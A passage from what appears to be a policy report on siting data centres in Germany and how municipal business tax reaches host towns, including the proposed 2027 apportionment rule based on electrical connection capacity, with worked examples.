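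The phrase gives a project a heavy advantage when an authority weighs it against other interests, such as nature conservation or the protection of a historic building. It does not replace a missing local development plan. In Groß-Gerau, it would have helped Vantage get later permits, but it would not have overridden the 18 councillors who voted no.

| Tool | Who must act | Could the town still refuse? |
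|---|---|---|
| List of preferred areas only | Federal government with its partners | Yes |
| Priority area in a regional plan | State or regional planning authority | It could not plan a conflicting use, but could usually leave the land unused |
| Special zone in a local development plan | Town council | Yes, because the council adopts the plan |
| Privileged status in the outer area | Bundestag, by changing the building code | Only for reasons in planning law |
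| Overriding public interest | Bundestag, by changing the Telecommunications Act | Yes, where the project needs a new local development plan |

For wind power, a federal statute requires the states to designate 1.4 percent of Germany's land for turbines by the end of 2027 and 2 percent by the end of 2032, with a different share for each state. A state that misses its target loses much of its power to keep turbines out of other areas. The data centre strategy contains nothing comparable. A percentage target would make little sense for an industry that needs a few hundred hectares, but the wind statute shows that the federation can require states to designate land.

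### The 2026 reform of the building code

A large reform of planning law was already under way while the government was supposed to be working on its concept. The cabinet adopted the bill on 27 May 2026 and planned for it to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Kriese 2026, *Die BauGB-Novelle 2026*). The Bundestag held its first reading on 25 June (CMS, *BauGB-Novelle Schnellere Bauleitplanung und mehr Digitalisierung*). The Bundesrat decided on its comments on 10 July, and the federal government passed them to the Bundestag with its reply in August (Bundesregierung 2026).

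The bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Städtebau- und Raumordnungsrechts* (2026), would change the procedure for all local development plans, including those for data centres. The early round of public consultation would become optional, and a repeat consultation after changes to the draft would become the exception. The bill would also set deadlines for the planning procedure, simplify the environmental assessment and make the whole process digital. As far as European law allows, people and environmental groups could no longer raise objections in court that they had failed to raise during the procedure.

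These changes could save a good deal of time for a town that wants a data centre, but they also give residents fewer chances to influence a plan before the council commits to a draft. A town can still hold the early consultation, and doing so would probably be wise for a project as contentious as a large data centre.

Another change comes closer to the idea of preferred areas. Each town has a preparatory land-use plan (*Flächennutzungsplan*), which shows broadly how it intends land across its whole territory to be used. At present, such a plan normally gives landowners no right to build. Under the bill, a town could use the plan to give "certain" projects in the outer area privileged status. The bill's introductory summary does not specify which kinds of project qualify. If data centres did, a town could mark a suitable brownfield outside the built-up area, and the developer would not need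 a separate local development plan. Unlike a nationwide privilege, this would leave the decision with the town.

The bill would also let towns experiment, within limits, with new kinds of special zone. It lists "communications and information infrastructure" among the economic interests that planners must consider, and that phrase seems broad enough to include data centres. After weighing that interest, the council could still decide against a data centre.

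At the federal level, the bill would create a legal basis for spatial plans that make the country more resilient, including for defence and civil protection. The government could perhaps argue that data centres belong in such a plan, because it often describes them as critical infrastructure. But a plan that included them would run into the limits the courts have set on detailed federal planning, and nothing in the bill's introduction suggests that the government intends this.

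The reform is mainly about housing. The original bill declared housing to be in the overriding public interest in certain plan areas with a tight housing market. On 4 December 2026, Rhein-Zeitung's *Baurecht* (2026) reported that the coalition had agreed to give housing priority nationwide, with quicker planning from 1 January. The Christian Democrats' parliamentary group called this priority a liberating step in *Baugesetzbuch Upgrade kommt*. Neither headline mentioned data centres. The new priority could count against a data centre if a town has to choose between it and housing for the same land.

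The requests from industry also suggest that the cabinet's bill did not give the industry what it wanted. CyrusOne registered its wish for privileged status two weeks after the cabinet adopted the bill, and in August Bitkom proposed using a different statute. On the evidence up to early December, data centre developers can expect some benefit from faster planning in general, but no designation specific to data centres.

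### Guidance, the Praxis-Check and good practice

The government also plans three measures to help the officials who deal with data centres.

The federal government wants to start by evaluating local site policies with the states and municipalities. It would use the results to develop a standard catalogue of criteria for assessing and ranking land, and then guidance for towns on attracting and building data centres. Some towns have dealt with data centres for years, but others are facing their first application and could use the catalogue as a starting point. It would also let councils compare their sites with others and see which problems are unusual, though it might equally give them better reasons for rejecting a data centre.

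The "Praxis-Check" is a review, conducted with operators, of planning law, building permits and the emissions permits for emergency generators. The government wants to find out what authorities can speed up under existing law and where the law needs changing. Generator permits look promising, because authorities might be able to speed them up without a change in the law if they all interpreted the air quality rules the same way.

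Hog and Frieser note that the Praxis-Check identifies possible improvements but does not bind anyone to make them. They doubt that the authorities can do much to shorten procedures that involve emissions or the protection of nature and species. Luther goes further, arguing that environmental requirements are often the main cause of delay because soil, water, nature and noise all typically need expert reports. It would rather see these requirements simplified than the formal steps. However, the government wants to speed up procedures "while maintaining environmental standards", which limits how far the requirements could be simplified. Luther also recommends more staff for the authorities, which the strategy does not provide.

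The third measure is a regular exchange between the federal government, the states and municipalities about what has worked in planning and permits. It should cost little, and existing working groups can host it. Its value depends on whether the participants produce something an official in a small town can use, such as a model contract or a checklist for a complete application.

| Measure | What it should produce | Position in early December 2026 |
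|---|---|---|
| Preferred areas | A concept for designating land | No concept and no sites published |
| Criteria catalogue and guidance | A common way to assess sites, then advice for towns | Neither published |
| Praxis-Check | Proposals for faster procedures | No findings published, and no change in law resulting from it |
| Good-practice exchange | Examples for authorities to copy | No collection published |

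In mid-July, Hog and Frieser wrote that the government had still not developed the land concept. Until it does, they said, choosing a site will depend largely on local conditions and individual negotiations, which is a planning risk for investors. The government has until March 2027 under its own timetable, and it may be working on all four privately. But investors cannot plan around unpublished work, and a concept published in March 2027 would leave less than four years to prepare sites and build on them before the end of 2030.

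### What Frankfurt and Hesse have tried

Frankfurt's data centre concept, which was already worrying operators in May 2022, marks suitable and excluded areas. According to Libbe, the city also set guidelines on location, mix of uses and building design, and linked the concept to its municipal heating plans.

The concept matters because Frankfurt, which drew it up, also adopts the local development plans. An operator who wants a new plan in an excluded area can expect a refusal. But the concept applies only within the city. An operator who cannfind a plot there can try one of the surrounding towns, which may have no concept and little experience with data centres. Groß-Gerau was in this position when it had to judge Vantage's 174 MW project, although there is no evidence that Vantage went there because of Frankfurt's policy.

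It is unclear whether the policy has made building faster. Libbe explains the city's aims but gives no figures for data centres built inside or outside the marked areas. The large capacity under construction in the region suggests that zoning did not stop growth, but it does not show that zoning helped. Planning researchers are still working out how much steering is useful. In December 2025, the Academy for Territorial Development in the Leibniz Association set up a working group to discuss this with planners and operators, and Libbe's institute is taking part.

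The state of Hesse has chosen to prepare for projects rather than make binding land designations. It already has a guide for municipalities, which the federal government wants to build on. On 26 March 2026, eight days after the federal cabinet's decision, Hesse presented a broader agenda, Land Hessen's *Zukunftsagenda Rechenzentren Hessen* (2026). The state wants projects to go first to places where land, realistically available grid capacity, data connections and the timetable for grid expansion fit together. Frankfurt would remain the core, with additional centres elsewhere in the state, especially on brownfields.

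In the short term, Hesse plans a model local development plan and model contracts, with clauses on energy supply, waste heat and compensation between neighbouring towns. In the medium term, it wants a statewide register of possible sites, listing their power, heat, water and fibre connections. A coordination office would link towns, authorities, grid operators and developers, and a "pre-check" would identify the main problems before a developer files a formal application. In the long term, Hesse aims to create a model region outside the Frankfurt area, with prepared land and coordinated procedures.

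That model region is the closest thing in Germany to the federal idea, and Hesse uses the same phrase, "especially suitable areas". The state also recognises that such areas are valuable because of the work done on them beforehand. But it listed the model region among its long-term tasks and named no location or date. The model plan may be useful sooner, because a small town could adapt it instead of paying consultants to draft every clause. Using it would be optional.

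The state of Hessen promises no extra state rules and relies on making the existing ones easier to apply. This probably suits operators, who complain about differences between the states. It also means that the register, once it exists, will show developers where a data centre could go without guaranteeing that the town will accept it.

### Schemes in Britain and France

The federal government refers to experience in other countries but doesn't name them. Britain and France are likely models. The British government announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025 and chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. It has since added others, including zones in north-east England and North Wales. It offers designated zones help with planning and with access to power. The French government presented 35 sites to investors around the time of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

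Both governments quickly reported large investment plans, but much remains to be done between an investment plan and an operating data centre. The schemes are less than two years old, so it is too early to tell whether designated sites open sooner than others. They do show that a government can publish specific places within months, which Germany has not done.

The British selection process may be more useful to Germany than the zones themselves. The British government invited local and regional authorities and developers to propose sites and explain how each would get a large supply of electricity. If Germany let towns apply to host a preferred area, it would begin with places whose councils were at least interested, and would not have to override anyone. But the willing towns may not have strong power lines, and a council can change its mind after an election.

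### Would designation raise land prices?

When a government marks a plot as one of the few suitable for a data centre, the owner will probably ask a higher price. Libbe lists land prices among the problems that come with the growth of data centres. A public map could also show speculators where to buy.

Higher land prices would probably have little effect on the data centre itself. Ignis planned to invest more than two billion euros in a data centre on about ten hectares at Wenzenbach, or at least 20,000 euros per square metre. If land there cost, for illustration, 300 euros per square metre and the price doubled, the project would become about 1.5 percent more expensive. The price would have to rise very steeply to determine whether such a project went ahead. A year's delay could easily cost the operator more than a doubling of the land price.

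A workshop or logistics firm cannot absorb the increase so easily. If hopes of a data centre raise prices across a commercial area, the firms priced out may be the ones that would have employed more people. The objection is therefore stronger for the town than for the investor.

Towns can limit the damage by putting forward land they already own, or by buying land or securing an option on it before the designation becomes public. The building code also provides a formal development procedure in which the town buys land at a price that excludes the gain expected from the development. The procedure is slow and legally demanding, so it suits a big brownfield better than a single plot. The government could also designate more sites than the industry needs, so that owners have to compete with one another. This would be difficult because sites with enough power are much rarer than sites with enough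 land.

### Would the sites have power?

eco reports that operators can wait up to seven years just for a commitment to connect them to the grid. If the government named a site in March 2027 and an operator applied only then, the commitment might not come until 2034. Luther notes that the grid in many regions lacks the capacity for a systematic expansion of data centres, and that none of the strategy's measures solves this.

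The government replies that grid operators will help choose the sites, which should rule out the worst ones. Their help does not reserve any capacity, because the rules that would allow this have only been promised. At Wenzenbach, choosing the site with TenneT's help would have meant deciding in advance whether the planned substation would serve a data centre or battery storage. A land concept alone cannot settle who gets scarce electricity.

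According to Luther, the transmission system operators announced that from April 2026 they would replace "first come, first served" for grid connections with a procedure based on how far a project has progressed. A project on a preferred area, with its land secured and a local development plan in place, ought to do well under such a procedure, so designation could improve its chances of a connection even without a special right to one. But the advantage depends on how much weight the operators give to planning status, and Gleiss Lutz found the government's strategy insufficiently coordinated with the reform.

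Hog and Frieser report that the European Commission's draft Cloud and AI Development Act of June 2026 would give data centres priority for grid connections if they use European chips or are especially energy-efficient. Member states and the European Parliament have yet to agree to it. If they do, a data centre outside any preferred area could qualify through its equipment and be connected before one inside a preferred area.

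## Why does a host town receive so little business tax today?

A data centre can earn its operator millions of euros a year while the host town collects very little municipal business tax, mainly because the tax office splits the tax base among municipalities according to the wages paid in each. This matters to councils because the business tax is their largest source of tax revenue. *Reform der Gewerbesteuer* (Beznoska, Hentze and Kauder, 2026) puts its net yield for 2024 at almost 69 billion euros, half of all municipal tax revenue. Most municipalities also spend more than they take in, and their combined deficit for 2025 was probably around 30 billion euros.

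### From profit to tax

The calculation starts with the company's taxable business profit for the year. The tax office multiplies it by 3.5 percent, a rate that is the same throughout Germany, to get the base amount (*Steuermessbetrag*). The office then apportions the base amount by wages, and each town applies its multiplier to its share:

Town's business tax = taxable profit × 3.5 percent × (wages paid in the town ÷ all wages the company pays) × the town's multiplier

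Suppose an operator makes a taxable profit of 20 million euros. It pays 9 million euros in wages in its headquarters city and 1 million in the town where its data centre stands. The base amount is 700,000 euros, and both places have a multiplier of 400 percent.

| | Headquarters city | Host town |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | €9 million | €1 million |
| Share of wages | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of the base amount | €630,000 | €70,000 |
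| Multiplier | 400 percent | 400 percent |
| Business tax | €2,520,000 | €280,000 |

The operator pays 14 percent of its profit in business tax, but only 1.4 percent of the profit reaches the host town. If the town has 25,000 people, its 280,000 euros comes to about 11 euros per resident. Across Germany, business tax brought in 889 euros per resident in 2023.

The town cannot keep all of the 280,000 euros either. Municipalities pass on part of their business tax to the federal and state governments through a levy (*Gewerbesteuerumlage*), currently 35 percent of their share of the base amount, so the host town would pay 24,500 euros and keep 255,500. It could raise its multiplier to 440 percent and collect another 28,000 euros from the data centre, but every other firm in town would also pay a tenth more.

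The Bundestag's research service explained in *Gewerbesteuerliche Anreize für Gemeinden zur Ansiedlung von Rechenzentren* (2024) why the tax is divided according to wages. The division is meant to compensate each municipality for the burdens a business causes on its territory. Wages roughly measure those burdens, since employees need roads, housing and schools. Where the company earns its profit makes no difference, so the host town would receive only 10 percent of the tax even if the data centre in the example had earned the whole 20 million euros.

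This payroll measure suits a factory much better than a data centre, whose neighbours mainly notice its use of land and electricity. According to *Garantiezahlungen und Gewerbesteuer bei Ansiedlungsvorhaben von Hyperscale-Rechenzentren*, an opinion by the advisory firm Baker Tilly (2024) for the economics ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, most of an operator's employees usually work in sales and administration, at the headquarters or another office. The data centre itself needs security guards and technicians for installation and maintenance. If an outside contractor employs these workers, their wages do not count towards the operator's payroll in the town.

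Baker Tilly added that the better-paid specialists may also work at the headquarters, which would reduce the host town's share further. The trade tax act limits this effect, because only the first 50,000 euros of each employee's annual pay count when the tax is divided between municipalities. The operator in the example would therefore need at least 180 employees at its headquarters and 20 at the data centre.

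### Why the profit itself may be low

Apportionment only divides the tax among municipalities. If the operator has no taxable profit, neither the host town nor the headquarters city receives anything.

#### Losses in the first years

A new data centre often makes a loss for tax purposes because the operator can deduct the cost of its equipment quickly. For movable equipment bought between July 2025 and the end of 2027, companies may deduct up to 30 percent of the remaining value each year. Servers, cooling units and generators can qualify. For buildings, companies can usually deduct only 3 percent of the original cost a year.

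Companies can also set old losses against later profits. For business tax, they can offset all of the first million euros of profit in a year, but only 60 percent of anything above that. The town therefore starts to receive some tax before the operator has used up its losses.

In the following calculation, the same operator makes a steady profit of 20 million euros a year before deducting the cost of new equipment. It buys equipment for 100 million euros at the start of the first year and deducts 30 percent of the equipment's remaining value each year.

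| Year | Deduction for equipment | Profit or loss for the year | Taxable profit after earlier losses | Business tax for the host town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €30.0 million | –€10.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | €21.0 million | –€1.0 million | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | €14.7 million | €5.3 million | €1.7 million | €24,000 |
| 4 | €10.3 million | €9.7 million | €3.5 million | €49,000 |
| 5 | €7.2 million | €12.8 million | €11.6 million | €162,000 |

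If the operator had spread the cost evenly over ten years, the town would have received 140,000 euros a year from the start. The total over the ten years would be the same, because the operator can deduct the 100 million euros only once. Fast depreciation therefore postpones the town's revenue, but the delay can last a long time if the operator keeps adding halls or replacing servers. This helps explain why the planning office in Groß-Gerau expected receipts to take at least about ten years to reach the forecast level.

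#### Profits in other companies

Many large operators belong to international groups, and the German company that runs the data centre does not always receive the customers' money. Baker Tilly examined published accounts to see how this works. Microsoft Deutschland MCIO, which ran data centres in the Frankfurt, Berlin and Magdeburg regions, had no income from outside customers. Microsoft's Irish company reimbursed its costs and paid it a commission. Equinix (Germany) had a similar arrangement with the group company Equinix EMEA B.V., and its accounts showed the commission instead of customer sales.

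The last column of the table applies the 14 percent from the example to each company's profit. The results are only rough, because accounting profit differs from taxable profit and multipliers vary.

| Company and year | Data centres | Revenue | Profit before tax | Employees | Business tax at 14 percent, all towns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinix (Germany), 2019 | 10 sites | €261.9 million | €33.0 million | 308 | €4.6 million |
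| InterXion Deutschland, 2020 | 17 | €201.5 million | €7.7 million | 203 | €1.1 million |
| Microsoft Deutschland MCIO, 2019/20 | Sites in three regions | €133.1 million | €6.3 million | 20 | €0.9 million |

InterXion's figure is about 63,000 euros per data centre, even before the tax office allocates a share to the company's offices. Equinix worked on commission but made the highest profit of the three, so a commission arrangement does not always leave a company with little taxable profit.

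These arrangements can be legal. German tax law requires companies in the same group to charge each other the prices that independent companies would agree on, and routine services are commonly priced at cost plus a margin. A group can argue that running a data centre is such a service, and that its software and brand earn most of the money elsewhere. Baker Tilly partly accepts this argument because it considers intangible assets crucial to the big cloud companies' revenue. But it warns that some structures move profits abroad for tax reasons, and it advises towns not to take an operator's profit forecasts at face value. A different apportionment rule would not give towns a share of the profits moved abroad, because it would divide only the profit taxable in Germany.

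Profits can also move within the country. Companies under common control can form a tax group (*Organschaft*), in which the parent pays business tax on the combined profit and the subsidiaries count as its establishments. If the operator in the example belonged to a group with 100 million euros in wages, the host town's share would fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. That share would apply to a larger profit if the other companies made money, but a loss elsewhere in the group could wipe out the tax on the data centre.

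The town receives more if the operator puts the data centre into a separate company that has its only establishment there and is not part of a tax group, because the tax base is then not split with other municipalities. A data centre company with a taxable profit of 10 million euros would then pay the town 1.4 million euros at a multiplier of 400 percent. The research service found that some operators had apparently already done this, and that guides for municipalities recommend it. However, the arrangement requires the operator's cooperation, and the town's revenue depends on how much profit the group leaves in the local company.

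#### Relief for property companies

Some operators rent their buildings from property companies, which can reduce the town's revenue further. Baker Tilly found that colocation operators usually do not own their sites, which often belong to real estate trusts or other investors. InterXion, for example, rented about 112,600 square metres in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf.

Under section 9 of the trade tax act, a company that only manages and lets its own real estate can deduct all the profit from it, so it owes no business tax on the rent. Its tenant can deduct most of the rent as a cost. If the operator in the example paid 8 million euros in rent out of its 20 million euros in profit, its taxable profit would fall by only about 7 million, because the law adds 950,000 euros of the rent back. The host town would lose roughly 99,000 of its 280,000 euros in business tax. This somewhat overstates the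 effect of renting, since an operator that owned the building could deduct depreciation and interest instead.

A colocation operator cannot claim the relief for its own business, because it sells power, cooling and security along with the space. A landlord can also lose the relief by letting technical equipment with the building, unless the income from this is very small. An investor is therefore most likely to get the relief if it lets only the land and the shell of the building. An operator cannot avoid business tax by moving its halls into a subsidiary and renting them back, because the act denies the relief where the property serves a shareholder's own business.

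Baker Tilly suggests that towns require the local operating company to buy the land itself. This would prevent the site from being owned by a property company registered somewhere with a low multiplier. It would also give the operating company a valuable asset, which matters if it has promised the town payments for many years.

### How much do host towns actually receive?

German tax secrecy prevents a town from publishing what an individual company pays, so the public figures are mainly estimates for whole regions. *Rechenzentren in Frankfurt am Main und der Region* (Bolwin, Ewald and colleagues, 2025) models the tax revenue from data centres in the Hessian part of the Frankfurt region. The study, prepared for the city's economic development agency and other public bodies, estimates that municipalities there received 27.3 million euros in business tax from data centres and their suppliers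 in 2023. Bolwin and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because large groups can book their profits elsewhere.

The data centres and their suppliers generated about 405 million euros in taxes of all kinds. Most of this was value-added tax, which goes largely to the federal and state governments. The federal government received 171 million euros and Hesse 104 million, while the region's municipalities received only 39 million, or around 10 percent of the total, including their shares of other taxes.

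Even the regional figure probably overstates how well a small host town does. Frankfurt accounts for three-quarters of the industry's economic output in the region, and operators such as Equinix and InterXion have their German headquarters there. The city therefore receives tax for their office staff as well as their data centre staff. A town with only server halls receives tax just for the data centre staff, which is the smaller part.

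Whether the revenue counts as "little" also depends on how else the town could use the land. Baker Tilly estimated that a small or medium-sized firm pays an average of 176,000 euros a year in business tax, and a very successful one 500,000 to a million. The host town in the example would earn more from the data centre than from one average firm, but ten average firms would pay 1.76 million euros, and a large data centre site may have room for that many. In Frankfurt, Bolwin and colleagues found that industry and services as a whole employed about seven times as many people per hectare of commercial land as data centres did. The comparison holds only if other firms want to come, and they may not if the site is contaminated or the local economy is weak.

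### Can a town ask for a different split?

Section 33 of the trade tax act already makes an exception where apportionment by wages produces a "manifestly unfair" result (*offenbar unbillig*). The tax office must then use a yardstick that better reflects the actual circumstances. The courts have interpreted this exception narrowly, although a data centre with few staff and a very large electricity bill seems an obvious candidate for it.

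Regional tax authorities used to divide the business tax from wind farms among municipalities half by wages and half by the value of the installations. In 2007 the Federal Fiscal Court, Germany's highest tax court, refused to depart from the standard division by wages in a wind farm case. It held that only particularly heavy and atypical burdens could justify an exception. Effects on the landscape, house prices and tourism did not count because they did not directly affect the municipal budget. Damage to local roads from heavy transport was not enough either.

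Other rulings suggest that data centre towns are unlikely to qualify for the exception. A company's need for an unusually large area relative to its workforce does not make the result manifestly unfair. In 2009 the court decided that an establishment with no wages could go without a share. Tax lawyers accept the exception where a company pays no wages at any of its establishments, because the normal formula then has nothing to divide by, but this does not apply to an operator with a staffed headquarters. The research service concluded that a data centre's land use alone would probably not justify the exception. It also knew of no case in which high energy consumption had done so, and noted that a town could offset some of the burden by using the waste heat.

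#### Yorizon's proposal

The data centre operator Yorizon nevertheless wants to use section 33. Its entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister dated 1 September, *Zerlegung der Gewerbesteuer gemäß § 33 GewStG* (2026), proposes that the tax office allocate 10 percent of the base amount according to wages and 90 percent according to the electricity used at each establishment. HOCHTIEF PPP Solutions, part of the construction group that co-founded Yorizon, had already entered the same formula there on 16 March, two days before the cabinet adopted its strategy.

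If the data centre in the example used 95 percent of the company's electricity, the host town's share would be:

10 percent × 0.10 + 90 percent × 0.95 = 86.5 percent

The host town would collect 2.42 million euros instead of 280,000, and the headquarters city would receive 378,000 instead of 2.52 million. The operator would still pay 2.8 million in total, because both places have the same multiplier. This helps explain why a company might lobby for the change, which would make its projects more attractive to towns at little or no cost to itself.

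Electricity use is also easy to measure and reflects the burden a data centre places on its surroundings more closely than wages do. Its main disadvantage is that if a company operates several data centres, a town where the company saved electricity would lose part of its share to towns where it did not.

The proposal's weak point is its legal basis. Section 33 is for individual cases that differ markedly from the norm, and a small workforce combined with high electricity use is normal for a data centre. If the tax authorities applied Yorizon's formula to the whole industry without changing the law, as they did with wind farms, the headquarters cities would have good reason to sue. The 2027 tax bill avoids this problem by adding a separate yardstick for data centres, based on electrical capacity, to the act.

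#### Agreement between the municipalities

Section 33 also allows the municipalities concerned and the company to agree on a different split, which then binds the tax office. They can do so even after the office has issued its apportionment decision. The Federal Fiscal Court approved such an agreement in 1968 for a transport company that served several municipalities.

Lawyers disagree about whether the parties to the agreement must first show that the normal result is manifestly unfair. The research service followed what it considered the majority view, that they need not. Baker Tilly saw a considerable risk that a court would require this and declare the agreement unlawful. The bigger obstacle is political, because the headquarters city in the example would have to give up some of its 2.52 million euros voluntarily and has little reason to do that for a data centre in another town.

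Baker Tilly therefore recommended that towns negotiate guaranteed payments from the operator in a private contract, on top of the business tax. It preferred a fixed annual sum, which would protect the town if profits fell but would not rise if profits were higher than expected. It also advised deducting from this sum all the business tax the operator pays, including the tax paid to the headquarters city, so that the company would not pay twice. It considered such contracts permissible in principle but wanted lawyers to examine each one closely, partly because a court might see the payment as a substitute for tax.

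### Other countries and the scope for reform

The research service also looked for a model abroad, but most European countries have no tax comparable to the German business tax. Among those that do, the service found none whose rules gave municipalities an incentive to attract data centres.

Austria's municipal tax is levied on wages, so even a very profitable data centre would bring a town little if it had few employees. Italy has a regional tax on production and, like Germany, divides it by wages when a company operates in several regions. Hungary's rules are more favourable to data centres because companies can, depending on their size, divide the tax base by staff costs, fixed assets or both. A formula based on assets would give much more weight to a building full of expensive equipment. Belgium has no business tax of the German kind, but its municipalities may levy charges on things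 such as energy consumption.

The research service thought a special rule for data centres would probably be constitutional. The Basic Law guarantees municipalities a tax source linked to local economic strength and the right to set their own multiplier, but not a particular amount of revenue. A headquarters city therefore could not insist on keeping the old formula just because it would lose revenue under the new rule. The new rule would have to be proportionate, which a court could judge only from its wording.

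Some tax lawyers oppose further exceptions because each one gives other industries a reason to ask for their own. Towns crossed by new power lines, for example, could demand a share of the tax. The research service mentioned this objection but also pointed out that parliament had already shown some flexibility. After the wind farm ruling, parliament introduced a special rule for dividing the tax from wind power, starting in 2009, and later extended it to solar power. In December 2024 it added a rule for energy storage, which took effect in 2025.

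## How would the new rule divide the tax?

The 2027 tax bill would add data centres to the industries with a special apportionment rule. Nine tenths of an operator's base amount would be divided according to the electrical connection capacity of its sites, and one tenth would still be divided according to wages. For the operator in the earlier example, with a taxable profit of 20 million euros, this would raise the host town's income from 280,000 euros a year to about 2.5 million. The government wants the rule to apply from the 2027 tax year, but parliament was still working on the bill in November 2026.

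### From the March promise to the bill

In March the cabinet promised only to examine a special yardstick for data centres. The leaders of the governing parties went further in early July, when they agreed on a 34-point programme for recovery and jobs that included the yardstick, according to eco's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Bundesministeriums der Finanzen für ein Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (2026). Most of the programme concerned income tax, the labour market and bureaucracy. The government dates the agreement to 2 July, while WTS's *Tax Weekly Ausgabe 21/2026* (2026), a tax consultancy's newsletter, gives 1 July.

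The finance ministry sent its draft to associations on 18 August and gave them three working days to comment. Eight national business federations, including those of industry, retail and the banks, called this far too short in their joint statement, *Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027* (Spitzenverbände der gewerblichen Wirtschaft, 2026). The cabinet adopted the bill on 2 September, and the chancellor sent it to the Bundesrat two days later (the adoption is reported in PwC Deutschland, *Bundeskabinett beschließt Einkommensteuerreform 2027*, 2026).

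The cabinet kept the main features of the ministry's data centre clause. The August draft already had the same nine-to-one split and measure of capacity, and it covered only companies that do nothing but run data centres.

The bill is number 21/8235 in the Bundestag. Leersch (2026) reported its introduction on 30 September in *Steuerreform mit Entlastung von zehn Milliarden Euro*, a notice from parliament's news service. Members first debated it on 8 October, according to dpa-AFX's *Steuerreform im Bundestag* (2026). The Bundesrat's comments reached the Bundestag as document 21/8823. On 30 October, Leersch (2026) reported in *Bundesrat verlangt Änderungen bei Zuschlagsbesteuerung* that the states wanted changes to the taxation of wage supplements.

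Leersch (2026), in *Sachverständige kritisieren die Einkommensteuerreform*, reported that several experts sharply criticised the reform at the finance committee's hearing on 4 November. One of them was Katja Rietzler of the Macroeconomic Policy Institute, which is close to the trade unions. Rietzler (2026), in *Einkommensteuerreformgesetz 2027*, listed the data centre rule among the bill's contents but mainly discussed inflation, child benefit and public budgets.

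The hearing is the last confirmed step. It is unclear whether the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have since passed the bill or changed the data centre clause. Both chambers must approve the bill, which is mostly about income tax, for the rule to take effect. The government estimates in its *Entwurf eines Einkommensteuerreformgesetzes 2027* (Bundesregierung, 2026) that the bill would cost municipalities around 900 million euros a year from 2028, mainly because they receive part of the income tax. Some states may object to these losses even if they support the data centre rule.

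A short delay would matter less for the data centre apportionment rule than for the rest of the bill. The government declared the bill especially urgent because employers have to apply the new income tax rates from January. Business tax for 2027 arises only at the end of that year, so the Bundestag could probably pass the rule some months late and still apply it to 2027.

### The clause and its formula

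The new clause would become number 4 in section 29(1) of the trade tax act. It would change only how the tax office divides the base amount:

Town's share = 0.1 × (wages paid in the town ÷ all wages the company pays) + 0.9 × (connection capacity in the town ÷ the company's total connection capacity)

The rule would measure data centres by their non-redundant connection capacity (*nicht redundante elektrische Nennanschlussleistung*). Data centres often have a second supply in case the first fails, and this backup does not count. A site with two 50 MW lines, one of them in reserve, therefore has a capacity of 50 MW. According to the government's explanatory notes, the figure to use is the maximum that the data centre's operator has agreed by contract with the grid operator or electricity supplier, even if the data centre does not yet draw that much.

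The clause takes its definition of a data centre from the Energy Efficiency Act, which is also being revised. The new definition covers facilities with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. It was not yet law in August, and eco asked the ministry to make this clear in the draft. The government expects the definition to take effect before parliament finishes the tax bill. If it does not, the tax clause would rely on a definition that is not yet law.

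The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which both places have a multiplier of 400 percent. All the connection capacity is in the host town.

| | Headquarters city | Host town |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wages | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of connection capacity | 0 percent | 100 percent |
| Share of the base amount today | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of the base amount under the bill | 9 percent | 91 percent |
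| Business tax today | €2,520,000 | €280,000 |
| Business tax under the bill | €252,000 | €2,548,000 |

The host town would get 1 percentage point of its share from wages and 90 from capacity. If it has 25,000 people, its income from the data centre would rise from about 11 euros per resident to 102. It would pass on about 223,000 euros to the federal and state governments through the usual levy, leaving it 2.33 million. The headquarters city would lose nine tenths of what it receives today.

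The operator pays 2.8 million euros either way, so the government's list of the bill's financial effects includes no gain or loss from the data centre rule. The government also expects no extra running costs for the tax offices, because they already use special rules to divide the tax in other industries.

The wording could slightly reduce the host town's share, because the clause adds up the connection capacity of all the company's establishments, and an office also has an electricity connection. If the headquarters had a connection of 0.5 MW and the data centre one of 20 MW, the host town's share would be 88.8 percent instead of 91 percent. The explanatory notes refer only to the data centre operator's contract, so the government may not have meant to count offices. The tax authorities could settle this in their guidance.

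The new rule would not help the town in years when the operator has no taxable profit. In the earlier calculation, where the operator bought equipment for 100 million euros and wrote it off quickly, the host town would still receive nothing in the first two years. Under the new rule, it would receive about 219,000 euros in the third year instead of 24,000, and 1.48 million in the fifth instead of 162,000.

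Towns would also have to wait until at least 2028 to learn their final share for 2027, because the tax office can fix the split only after the operator has filed its return. The office can adjust the operator's advance payments before then.

### When the multipliers differ

In the example, the rule moves 567,000 euros of the base amount from the headquarters city to the host town. The operator's total tax falls if the host town's multiplier is lower than the headquarters city's, rises if it is higher, and stays the same if the two are equal.

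| | Both 400 percent | Headquarters 460, host town 380 | Headquarters 380, host town 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host town's income under the bill | €2,548,000 | €2,420,600 | €2,930,200 |
| Operator's total today | €2,800,000 | €3,164,000 | €2,716,000 |
| Operator's total under the bill | €2,800,000 | €2,710,400 | €3,169,600 |
| Change for the operator | None | –€453,600 | +€453,600 |

Big cities usually have higher multipliers than small towns, so an operator with its headquarters in a big city and its servers outside it would often pay less tax than today. In the middle column, the two municipalities together lose the 453,600 euros that the operator saves.

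The host town's multiplier would also matter much more when an operator chooses a site. At present, the operator in the example would save only 70,000 euros a year by building in a town with a multiplier of 300 percent instead of 400. Under the bill it would save 637,000. That is still small compared with the cost of a large data centre, and a low tax rate cannot make up for a lack of power at the site. But where two neighbouring towns could connect to the same substation, the operator would have a reason to press each for a lower multiplier. A town that cut its multiplier to win the project would have to cut it for all its other businesses too.

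### Two towns with data centres

Many operators have data centres in more than one town. Suppose the company in the example has 80 MW of connection capacity in town A and 20 MW in town B. It pays 600,000 euros in wages in A and 400,000 in B, because even a small site needs guards and technicians around the clock. It still pays 9 million euros in wages at its headquarters, and all three places have a multiplier of 400 percent.

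| | Headquarters city | Town A (80 MW) | Town B (20 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wages | 90 percent | 6 percent | 4 percent |
| Share of connection capacity | 0 percent | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Share of the base amount under the bill | 9 percent | 72.6 percent | 18.4 percent |
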